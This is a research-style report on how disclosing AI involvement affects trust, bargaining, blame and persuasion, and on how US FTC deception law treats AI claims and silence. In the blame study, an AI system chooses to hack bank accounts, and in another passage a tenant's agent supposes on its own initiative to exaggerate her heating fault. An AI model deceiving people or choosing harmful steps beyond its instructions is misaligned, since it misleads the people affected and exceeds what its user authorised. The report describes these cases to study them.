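Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues' *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) examines how people treat a counterpart they know to be AI. In the study, 2,905 people played five short games for money that test fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a human player, who still received the earnings.

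When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, they made lower offers and showed less trust. Average expected earnings were 6% lower than when they dealt with a human directly, and the loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperating or cheating, to 10% in the ultimatum game. The researchers found no loss when players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, even though players tended to expect others to use it.

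Dvorak and colleagues also compared players who had chosen to hand their decision to ChatGPT with players whose decision the computer had handed over at random. Only the choice to delegate might reveal something about a person's character, yet people treated both groups about equally generously. The lower offers people made therefore don't look like a punishment for choosing to delegate.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), the newest of these experiments, put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal that left out the third. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labeled "Human" or "AI" and didn't know their own label. Players labeled "AI" therefore had no reason to play differently, so any systematic difference in their earnings would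 come from how others responded to the label.

In groups with both labels, players marked "AI" earned about 18% less per round than players marked "Human". They were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2%, but most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined. Even in their opening offers, players marked "Human" who faced one opponent of each kind offered about 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

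The researchers told some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents, and told others that players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The gap was 16.0 pence per round under the first description and 14.8 under the second. The difference wasn't significant, but the data don't rule out a modest one. People may have given the AI less because they thought no human would lose out, in which case those told about delegation misunderstood whom the AI acted for. They may instead have understood and not cared, or expected an AI to settle for less. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

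A landlord and a tenant have a lease, a history and legal duties to each other, unlike three strangers dividing points for a bonus of at most £3.06. But if the result also applies to them, disclosing her agent could get Ana worse renewal terms as well as lower her landlord's opinion of her.

### Who gets the blame when an agent causes harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. In one of their experiments, about 160 people read one of three versions and then rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100:

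| What the user chose | What the AI chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking | Nothing; it followed instructions | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | To do it by hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | To seek money and to get it by hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed whoever had chosen the harmful step, even when the AI carried it out. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. In a further experiment that added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. This reduced the causal role they assigned to the user, but not to the AI.

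If people reason the same way about everyday agents, a landlord who learns that Ana's agent chose to exaggerate her heating fault will blame Ana less than if she had told it to. But the participants were onlookers judging a crime, the hacking of bank accounts, so someone an agent has misled may be less lenient toward the person it acts for.

The AI can't pay for the damage, however, so any blame that people assign to it has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained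 that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on part of the AI's share of the blame once the AI was excluded. Some of this happened because jurors scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could check, the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share. One juror had assigned 15% to the AI and 40% to the company that deployed it. With the AI excluded, the juror cut the company's share to 30% and raised both the victim's and the user's.

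Everyone in these two studies knew that AI was involved, so neither shows whether a disclosure changes who gets the blame. They do suggest that a customer who reads "our AI agent made this mistake" may put part of the blame on the AI, and may then blame the company less. The company couldn't use that argument in a California court. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, reports that the state's AB 316 has ruled out this defence since January 2026 for anyone who built, adapted or used the AI. The customer isn't necessarily wrong to blame the AI morally, but would be wrong to expect it to answer for the harm.

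### Being informed and being moved

People's opinions, offers and blame are unreliable signs that they have understood a disclosure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on messages that argued for policies, so its evidence is about content. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told a third group nothing.

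The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Yet 94.6% of those who saw the label believed that AI was the author.

This result is a success if labels are meant to tell people what they are reading, but a failure if they are meant to weaken AI propaganda. The reaction may have been milder because the label described the AI as an expert, and because 31% of those who saw no label already thought AI had written the message.

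In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, disclosure changed people's judgements, but not in a useful direction. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, made to look like posts on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. ChatGPT had written all eight, four from accurate information and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Some appeared, at random, under a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI", which was true of every post. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, the reverse of what Lin and Zhang had predicted.

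The notice may have made people less sure of their own judgement. In a pretest, the researchers had picked accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of five and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Unsure readers may choose a rating nearer the middle, which would lower the scores of accurate posts and raise those of false ones. A general distrust of AI would have lowered both, as AI labels on pictures did in the American and European experiment described earlier, and a general admiration for it would have raised both. This explanation is a guess, but it would mean that readers used a correct fact about authorship to judge whether the posts were accurate, which authorship doesn't settle.

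### Whether the penalty is a correct inference

Someone could object that the disclosure penalty is a sign that disclosure works. People who let AI write for them usually put in less effort, and some never read the result. A landlord who trusts Ana's email less because AI wrote it may have understood the label correctly.

The best evidence comes from *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026). A first group of participants earned a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in pictures, and most of them could look up an AI system's answers. A second group of 491 British adults then saw how many of the five tasks a person had solved with AI. They could spend some of their own 40 pence to destroy that person's bonus, at five pence per penny spent, and they gained nothing by doing so. The more someone had used AI, the more of the bonus they destroyed,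 with an average of 36% for people who had used AI for all five tasks.

The participants knew exactly how much AI the others had used, and they judged only people with perfect scores, so the quality of the work was the same. The people they judged differed in effort, and many participants were willing to pay to punish those who had put in less. At least part of the penalty therefore doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

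Participants also judged people whose AI use was only self-reported. They punished people who claimed to have used no AI more harshly than people confirmed to have used none, presumably because they didn't believe the claim. But they punished heavy users who admitted their use less harshly than heavy users whose use was on record. Ana may therefore gain little by writing "no AI used" under an email, but she may benefit slightly from disclosing that AI wrote one.

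Recipients may also be right to suspect that nobody checked an agent's work closely. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. The paper found that managers reviewed an AI system's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker rather than software.

Other results don't fit the objection well. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people made lower offers even when the other player had never chosen to use ChatGPT, so laziness can't be the reason. Godazgar and colleagues found a large penalty in a game where players described as AI moved as often as anyone else. Using AI for two sentences of an apology saves very little effort, yet it made one reader in the Japanese study doubt the whole letter. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, the penalty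 disappeared once readers learned that AI had only polished or drafted the article, so part of the penalty came from assuming that AI had done more.

The inference can be right on average and still be wrong about Ana. She may have spent an hour with a chatbot on a complaint in her second language, while her neighbour typed one in thirty seconds without any help. The landlord can't tell from the label "AI-generated" how much time she spent.

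To separate a correct inference from a misreading, researchers would need to know both what senders did and what recipients believed they did. They could ask people to write real messages, some alone, some with an AI tool and some through an agent that sends them automatically. Software would record how long each sender spent and whether they opened the final text. Recipients would see the message with its label, estimate both of these things and rate the sender. They would then see the true record and rate the sender again. The results would differ as follows:

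- If the penalty is a correct inference, the estimates will match the records and the second rating will be close to the first.
- If it is a misreading, recipients will underestimate what the sender did and their ratings will rise once they see the record.
- If people simply dislike AI in messages, they will still rate the sender lower than someone who spent just as long on a message and read it just as carefully without AI.

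Nakano and colleagues' data can't show whether readers judge a sender's effort correctly, because the researchers invented both the authors and the percentages, so there was no real effort to judge. Testing this would require a sample that includes people who worked hard with AI and people who worked carelessly without it. Otherwise effort and AI use would go together, and nobody could tell which one recipients were reacting to.

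## What do people assume when nothing is disclosed?

Suppose a landlord gets emails from four tenants in one week, and one ends with the line "sent by an AI agent". The landlord may conclude that the other three tenants wrote their own emails, since those have no such line. Nobody would have reasoned this way before such notices existed. A disclosure scheme can therefore lead people to assume that a person wrote any message without a notice, whether or not the scheme's designers intended this.

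That meaning is more reliable when more of the people who use AI disclose it. If all of them did, the landlord could be sure that an email without a notice came from a person, but if hardly any did, the missing notice would be almost no evidence of that. The studies below cover what people assume about unlabelled messages and social media posts, and how often AI content of this kind goes unlabelled. None of them tested an unlabelled booking, offer or reply that an agent had sent.

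### Most people assume a human writer

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar ran two experiments with 1,301 American adults, which Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes. In the first, 647 people imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a friend's thank-you note, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had drafted all the emails, but participants got one of four accounts of where theirs came from. They then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which zero is the average for that email:

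| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it word by word, without AI | 0.39 |
| It could be entirely AI's work or entirely Alex's | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Alex's average rating was 1.69 standard deviations lower when the email was AI-written than when it was human-written. The average rating of the Alex who used AI would fall at roughly the 5th percentile of ratings for the Alex who didn't. This is an extreme case because Alex hadn't changed a word of the AI's email, but Sahebi and colleagues also found a penalty.

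People who weren't told who wrote the email rated Alex as highly as people who knew Alex had written it. The second experiment, seven months later, gave the same result with 654 new participants and more informal messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Participants also estimated the sender's effort, and those given no information assumed as much mental effort as those who knew a human had written the message.

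According to Molnar's summary in The Conversation, people who used AI at least every other day formed the same good impression as everyone else when they had no information about AI use. Zhu and Molnar had expected frequent users to be more suspicious. These users also penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than others did.

These ratings are indirect evidence because they measure what people thought of Alex, not who they believed had written the email. Participants may have suspected AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt. In the policy-message experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly a third of the people who saw no label thought AI had written the message, but the question may have given them the idea. Zhu and Molnar's third group shows that this can happen, since people in it rated Alex lower once they learned that AI was a possibility.

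Even then, they didn't seem to think it likely that AI had written the email. The third group's score was 0.26 below that of the group who knew Alex had written it, while the AI group's was 1.33 below. If people average the two impressions according to how likely they think each origin is, they put the chance of AI at about 19%. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may not average this way. People may consider a false accusation worse than misplaced trust, and so rate Alex kindly even when they have stronger suspicions.

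It is unclear whether 19% is too low, though the phrase "blissfully ignorant" implies that it is. Zhu and Molnar compare it with the 46% of participants who had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that figure includes people who did so only once or only for light editing. The share of messages written entirely by AI could easily have been below 19% in November 2024, when the first experiment took place. Assuming a human writer may have been sensible then, but it becomes less accurate as more people have AI write their messages.

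### Labels on some pictures slightly help the others

Once labels are common, people could see unlabelled items as more authentic than before because other items carry a label. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested it in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a study of 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis.

Each participant saw 12 posts in random order, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For every post, participants answered whether the event shown had taken place.

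Seeing some labelled pictures raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), which would move an average rating from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by about five times as much, 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading".

More belief in unlabelled pictures is a problem only if the pictures are fake. In this experiment, belief rose significantly for real photographs (by 0.024 on a scale from zero to one) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). The difference between the two wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question. So the labels may mostly have helped people trust real photographs, which would be a benefit.

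People may have drawn too weak a conclusion from the missing labels. Half of the 12 pictures were real, compared with two thirds of the nine without a label. Someone who knew these proportions and had no other clue should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled picture was real. Participants' ratings rose by about two points on a 100-point scale. But they didn't know the proportions, and they could also judge each picture by how it looked.

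The participants' average age was 31 and they rated their internet skills highly, so older users may react differently. Most of the pictures were political. Participants were asked whether an event had happened, not whether AI had made the picture, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people read "no label" as "no AI". The effect could be larger where people know the law requires labels, because they would have a reason to expect one.

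### How often platforms label AI content

European law now creates that expectation to some extent. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required machine-readable marks on synthetic content, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. People who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic pictures, audio or video that could pass for genuine) must disclose this visibly, but the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many of the people who post them. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way for large platforms to reduce the risks they create.

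Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, measured how often Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-made content. In August they collected 10,722 posts by searching for topics such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and for words connected with AI. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among the 400 that came from the topic searches, they found 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Of all the AI-made content in the 500 posts, 58% was disclosed by either a platform label or a visible mark such as a watermark.

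In September the researchers also uploaded 17 pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools to see whether the platforms would label them automatically. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI that a platform could have detected. Within a day the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The rate was 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok and 41% on X.

The uploads were close to a best case, because nobody had tried to remove those signs. Actual posters may have removed them, deliberately or by accident, since platforms often strip them from files that users download and repost. The 33% probably also overstates how many deepfakes carry a label. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear evidence, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some labels are also easy to miss, since 40% of those on Instagram appeared only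 in the post's description, where viewers have to click to find them.

### What "no label" is worth

In the first search, 43 of the 400 posts were deepfakes, and 14 of those were labelled. A user who assumed that unlabelled posts were free of deepfakes would have been correct for 92% of them. That is mostly because deepfakes were scarce, since someone who assumed that all 400 posts were genuine would have been correct for 89%. The user would still have missed 29 of the 43 deepfakes, or about two in three.

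The same calculation works for any mix of content. If *a* is the share of items that are AI-made and *r* is the share of those that carry a label, and no human-made item is labelled by mistake, then the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is

*a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ar*).

The numerator is the AI content that escaped labelling, and the denominator is everything without a label. Some examples:

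| Share of AI items that carry a label | If 10% of all items are AI-made | If 25% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| One third | 7% | 18% | 40% |
| 60% | 4% | 12% | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

Assuming that unlabelled content was made without AI becomes riskier as AI content spreads, even if platforms keep labelling the same share of it. If platforms label 60% of AI content, about one unlabelled item in 25 is AI-made when AI content is 10% of the total, and more than one in four when it is 50%. At that 50% share, platforms would have to label about 90% of AI content to keep the AI-made share of unlabelled items below 10%.

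The formula is also too optimistic because it treats every AI item as equally likely to escape a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among posts they had located using words like "deepfake" and "madewithai", whose posters were often open about using AI. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label, so a missing label is weakest as evidence in the cases where viewers most need it.

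The top row of the table applies to Ana's landlord. No platform scans ordinary emails and labels the ones AI wrote, and few senders disclose it themselves. If a quarter of tenants' emails come from AI tools or agents, about a quarter of the emails without a notice do too.

### The FTC and goods with no label

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, long presumed that buyers would assume a product was American if it had no country of origin on it. Unless a company rebutted that presumption with evidence, it had to disclose any significant foreign content in its unmarked goods.

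The presumption had some basis in how goods were labelled. Customs law required imported goods to be marked with their country of origin, while most American goods needed no mark. If importers obeyed the law, a missing mark was good evidence that at least the last major step of manufacture happened in the United States, though many of the product's parts could still be foreign.

In 1996 the FTC asked for comments on whether the public still assumed that unmarked goods were American, and only three organisations responded on this point. A bicycle manufacturers' association said it depended on the product, and largely on how common foreign goods were in that market. The car workers' union thought a missing label could still mislead buyers to some degree. Watch producers said the public was no longer likely to assume this.

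The FTC's *Proposed Guides for the Use of U.S. Origin Claims* (1997) announced the end of the presumption. Manufacturing had become global, the agency reasoned, and consumers appeared increasingly aware of it. From then on, it would require sellers to disclose the foreign origin of unmarked goods only if there was some evidence, for that particular type of product, that a significant minority of consumers

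- regarded the country of origin as material, meaning that it mattered to their decision, and
- believed that the goods were domestic when they had no label.

The same notice separately proposed guides that would have relaxed the standard for "Made in USA" claims. The FTC abandoned them that December and kept its older "all or virtually all" standard (*Enforcement Policy Statement on U.S. Origin Claims*, 1997).

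Under the presumption, a seller had to show that buyers didn't assume unmarked goods were American. The new test moved the burden of proof to anyone claiming that they did. The FTC's explanation cited general facts about trade and public awareness, but no survey of what buyers thought about unmarked goods.

Zhu and Molnar's results are evidence against similar reasoning about AI, that because everyone has heard of ChatGPT, nobody can still presume that a person wrote an email. The heavy users of AI in their study knew that AI can write messages, and many had sent such messages themselves, but they didn't apply this knowledge to the email they were reading. Buyers in 1997 may have made the same mistake about unmarked goods, in which case the FTC dropped its presumption too early.

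### How to tell when people stop presuming a human

The FTC's two-part test is a useful guide to what researchers would have to show about messages. There is already strong evidence for the first part, that AI use is material to recipients, since learning of it changed their opinion of Alex so much. The second part depends on what recipients believe when they are told nothing, and showing that requires better evidence than ratings of the sender.

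Ratings could mislead researchers about what people assume, because they depend on how much people mind AI. Suppose that in five years nobody thinks less of someone who uses AI to write. Unlabelled emails would then get the same scores as emails labelled human-written or AI-written. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that people still presumed a human writer, even if they assumed that AI had written most of their mail.

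A better study would avoid suggesting the answer. Participants could read a message and describe in their own words how they thought it had come about, and only then answer a direct question about AI. To cover agents, the researchers would also need to ask whether participants thought the sender had read the message and decided to send it, because someone could assume that Ana used a chatbot to write her email and still be sure that she sent it herself.

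Researchers would then need to compare the answers with records of real messages. If AI had written 40% of a sample of tenants' emails, recipients who had stopped assuming a human writer would put the chance of AI at around 40%, and recipients who put it near zero would still be assuming one. The spread of answers matters as much as the average, because the FTC's test depends on what a significant minority of recipients understand. A disclosure could still be necessary even if three quarters of recipients were well informed.

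The bicycle makers' comment suggests repeating the study for each type of message. A customer who opens a chat window on a bank's website may already expect a bot, but someone reading a condolence letter probably doesn't. Expectations could also change quickly, and Zhu and Molnar's second experiment is well over a year old.

### Why honest senders lose

If people assume a human wrote any message that comes without a disclosure, those who disclose AI use are at a disadvantage. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, a sender named Alex scored −0.94 after admitting to using AI, 1.37 points below the 0.43 Alex scored when participants knew nothing about the sender. Molnar told Dolan that people who use AI come across as more polished, with no damage to their image unless they admit it, and asked, "And why would they?" People who write without AI are also at a disadvantage, because they compete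 with polished text and get no extra credit for their effort.

A sender might still disclose for fear of being found out. Suppose the chance of discovery is *q*, and a sender who is found out suffers the usual penalty for AI use plus an extra one for hiding it. Disclosing is better only if the extra penalty is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times the usual one. If half of silent senders are found out, the extra penalty must be larger than the usual one, and if one in ten is found out, it must be more than nine times as large. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports research in which the threat of exposure could motivate people to comply with a disclosure policy, provided that the organisation enforced it strictly, which a landlord has no means of doing.

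In theory the problem could correct itself. If recipients became suspicious of silence, people who write without AI would have a reason to say so, and recipients would gradually come to take silence as a sign of AI use. Disclosing AI use would then do writers little harm, since recipients would already assume it. But this would require recipients to be suspicious of silence, and Zhu and Molnar found that they aren't. It would also require them to believe people who say they used no AI, which Niszczota and Grützner's participants apparently didn't.

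Automatic labels avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on the sender's honesty. Creators had applied about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had applied the rest. The company behind Ana's app could add a notice to every message its agent sends, so that Ana would never have to decide whether to disclose it. But if a rival app sent the same messages without a notice, Ana would have good reason to switch.

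## When does the FTC treat a claim or a silence about AI involvement as deceptive?

People who keep quiet about AI usually get the benefit of the doubt, so it matters whether the law makes silence risky. In the United States, the broadest relevant rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 doesn't mention AI, but the FTC has used it against a dating site that passed off software as women and a company that sold a "robot lawyer". Most of the cases concern messages and paid services, so they are closer to Ana's situation than experiments on labelled articles and pictures are, but none involved an agent acting for a private individual.

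### The three elements

In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew a test from its past decisions. A business deceives consumers if

1. it makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead them,
2. they are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct.

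A representation can be express or implied. "A member of our team wrote this" is express, while a chat window with a first name and a photograph may imply the same thing. The FTC can often work out an implied meaning from the message itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumers' testimony or a copy test, which is a survey experiment that measures what people think a claim means. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone.

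Silence is harder to judge than a claim. An omission is deceptive if people needed the missing fact to avoid being misled by a claim, a sale or a reasonable expectation. But a business has no general duty to reveal everything its customers would find useful.

In two older cases cited in the statement's notes, the outcome depended on what buyers would assume. Peacock Buick, a car dealer, sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. The FTC held that the silence could mislead, because some buyers would assume from the price that the cars hadn't been used unusually hard. In the other case, Leonard Porter sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the FTC's lawyers argued that buyers would take them for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had no evidence that buyers assumed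 this, and the commissioners couldn't determine it by looking at the goods.

The second element protects companies from liability for far-fetched readings, such as the belief a few people may hold that "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, an example the FTC uses. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a material practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

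The statement doesn't specify what percentage counts as a significant minority. In a case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court was unwilling to overturn a finding of deception even if the advertisement had misled only 10 or 15% of buyers. By that measure, "with AI assistance" would be a risky label for text that AI wrote in full. Among the people in Rae's experiment whose answers showed who they thought had done the writing, 36% took that label to mean that the human had. The texts weren't advertisements, so the share could differ for a commercial message.

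The third element, materiality, is probably the easiest to show for AI. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing fact. In other cases it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey or a price difference. It takes people's preferences as given, so for materiality it doesn't matter whether the disclosure penalty is a fair inference about effort or a plain dislike of machines. The lower offers people made to AI in the bargaining games would be relevant evidence because they show a change in conduct.

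### Net impression and "clear and conspicuous"

The FTC judges the net impression that a reasonable person takes away from the whole message or transaction. A federal court described this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For example, the FTC found that advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that science had proved it superior, although few of them used the word "established". An email that opens "Sam here, just back from lunch!" could likewise leave the impression that a human wrote it, even if it has a notice at the bottom that some messages are automated.

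Whether a disclosure is enough depends on how people read it. In one case, the FTC agreed that fine print couldn't correct a supermarket's advertisements because hardly anyone who saw them would read it. The FTC has accepted fine print for a qualification of limited relevance. A disclosure can also come too late, because a business that makes its first contact through deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. An AI sales agent that poses as a person for ten minutes before revealing that it is an AI may break the law in this way.

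Regulators call an adequate disclosure "clear and conspicuous". The 1983 statement requires disclosures to be legible and understandable. The FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, define the phrase as hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and state that online disclosures should be unavoidable.

The messaging app Sendit provides an example of inadequate disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed after a referral from the FTC, reproduces the app's purchase screens. They show a large "unlock all" button with the weekly price underneath in tiny, pale grey type.

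A visible disclosure can also fail because people don't understand it. In 2014 the FTC settled with JDI Dating, whose dating sites sent new members messages from computer-generated profiles. The company had marked those profiles with a small "v" inside a "c", for "Virtual Cupid". The FTC thought that users were unlikely to notice the symbol, let alone understand it. JDI paid $616,165, according to Fortune (2016).

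Existing AI labels can fall short of both parts of the definition. Most of Rae's participants apparently overlooked the credits, and they disagreed about what "with AI assistance" meant. Because of that disagreement, a company could print the label in large type and still not make a clear disclosure.

### Machines passed off as people

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people seeking affairs. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the FTC alleged that the site's welcome message promised new members "thousands of women" in their city. In 2014 the site had 28,417 "engager profiles", all but three of them female, which staff had built from the photographs and details of members inactive for at least a year. The site used these profiles to send "winks", automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits, and anyone who wanted to write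 back had to pay. Members could not tell these profiles from real ones.

The FTC charged the site with representing, "expressly or by implication", that the messages came from "actual women interested in communicating". The FTC therefore didn't need a sentence stating that a person had written a particular message, because the welcome message and the profiles together conveyed that.

The FTC (2016) obtained a judgment of $8.75 million and agreed to suspend part of it once the operators paid $828,500. The operators paid the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. These sums are little guide to the penalty for using fake profiles of women, because the settlement also covered a data breach that had exposed 36 million users.

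NGL Labs ran an app that let people invite anonymous comments from their friends. According to the FTC, the company began sending users computer-generated messages in 2022, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", that seemed to come from people they knew. It then offered to reveal the sender for up to $9.99 a week, but paying users got only hints, such as the type of phone. ZwillGen, a law firm, says there were millions of fake messages. In July 2024 the company and two founders agreed to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 penalty. The proposed order also prohibited them from misrepresenting who sent messages on any app.

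Sendit worked similarly on a larger scale. The Department of Justice alleges that the company sent fake messages about 279 million times or more between 2021 and 2024, using a list of just over 175 messages. It did not label them until around late 2024. Paid hints about three fake messages all gave the same information, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. One charge is that the company misrepresented "the nature and origin of messages". The founder had also told Apple he would make sure real humans sent all the messages.

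Users in these cases believed that a person had written to them and that this person was a friend or an interested woman, when the sender was a company trying to sell them a subscription. The cases don't depend on how advanced the software was, since Sendit's list of stock lines would hardly count as AI today.

Someone who gets a message from an AI agent usually makes only the first mistake, about who chose the words. If a real friend had told an agent to send a compliment through NGL, the recipient would have been right that the friend was interested. These cases don't show whether the FTC would have objected to that message. The NGL order doesn't help much either, since most people would call Ana the sender of an email that her agent wrote.

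The cases also carry limited legal weight. The operators of Ashley Madison and NGL settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC was right about the fake messages. Sendit's operators were still asking for the complaint's dismissal in March 2026 (MLex, *Sendit messaging app files reply*, 2026). The companies also profited directly from users' mistake, which made materiality obvious. The FTC would have a harder case against a business that uses an agent only to answer questions faster.

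### Companies that overstated their AI

The same test works in the other direction, when a company claims more AI, or better AI, than it has. NGL did this too, by promising "world class AI content moderation" that, according to the FTC, failed to filter out bullying. In five other cases the exaggeration was the main charge or a large part of it:

| Company | Authority | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged or found |
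|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% |
| Air AI | FTC, 2025 | Its conversational AI could replace human representatives | The product could not do so as advertised |
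| Presto Automation | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2025 | Its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-taking | The vast majority of orders needed human help |
| Nate | Justice Department and SEC, 2025 | Its shopping app completed purchases by AI | Human contractors completed them, and the automation rate was effectively zero |

DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers of the limits of its service. Workado's case matters to anyone who hopes to use AI detection instead of disclosures. If half of tenants' emails came from AI, a landlord who checked them with a detector that was 53% accurate would do little better than a coin toss.

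The FTC has kept bringing such cases, and in August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). In comments for the think tank TechFreedom on the agency's proposed AI policy, Sayyed (2026) treats DoNotPay and Workado as ordinary applications of the deception rules to a new technology. That seems right, because each company made a specific, checkable claim about performance.

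The Presto and Nate cases come closest to showing how much human work a company can use while claiming that AI does the job. Presto sold voice ordering to restaurants. The SEC, which protects investors, found that Presto had falsely claimed its system eliminated human order-taking and had failed to disclose that its earlier units ran on another company's speech recognition. Presto settled, and the SEC imposed no fine.

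Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for an app that was supposed to buy things from any online shop with one tap. According to prosecutors, he told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in edge cases, but workers in a Philippine call centre completed practically all the orders by hand.

The two cases suggest that a company can't credit AI with work that people mostly do. They leave open whether "our AI takes your order" is acceptable if people step in for one order in twenty, or one in five. The FTC would look at what a significant minority of customers understood, which a survey could measure. The SEC and the prosecutors were concerned with what investors thought they were buying, so they had no reason to ask about customers. Investors care about the share of human work because labour is expensive, while a drive-through customer may care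 only whether the order is right, or may want to know that a stranger is listening.

### What the FTC said about agents in 2026

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that a business remains responsible for what happens when it gives software the power to act, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He also criticised describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way for companies to escape liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him comparing an agent to a tool that simply does what someone tells it to, and saying that "audit trails tell the real story".

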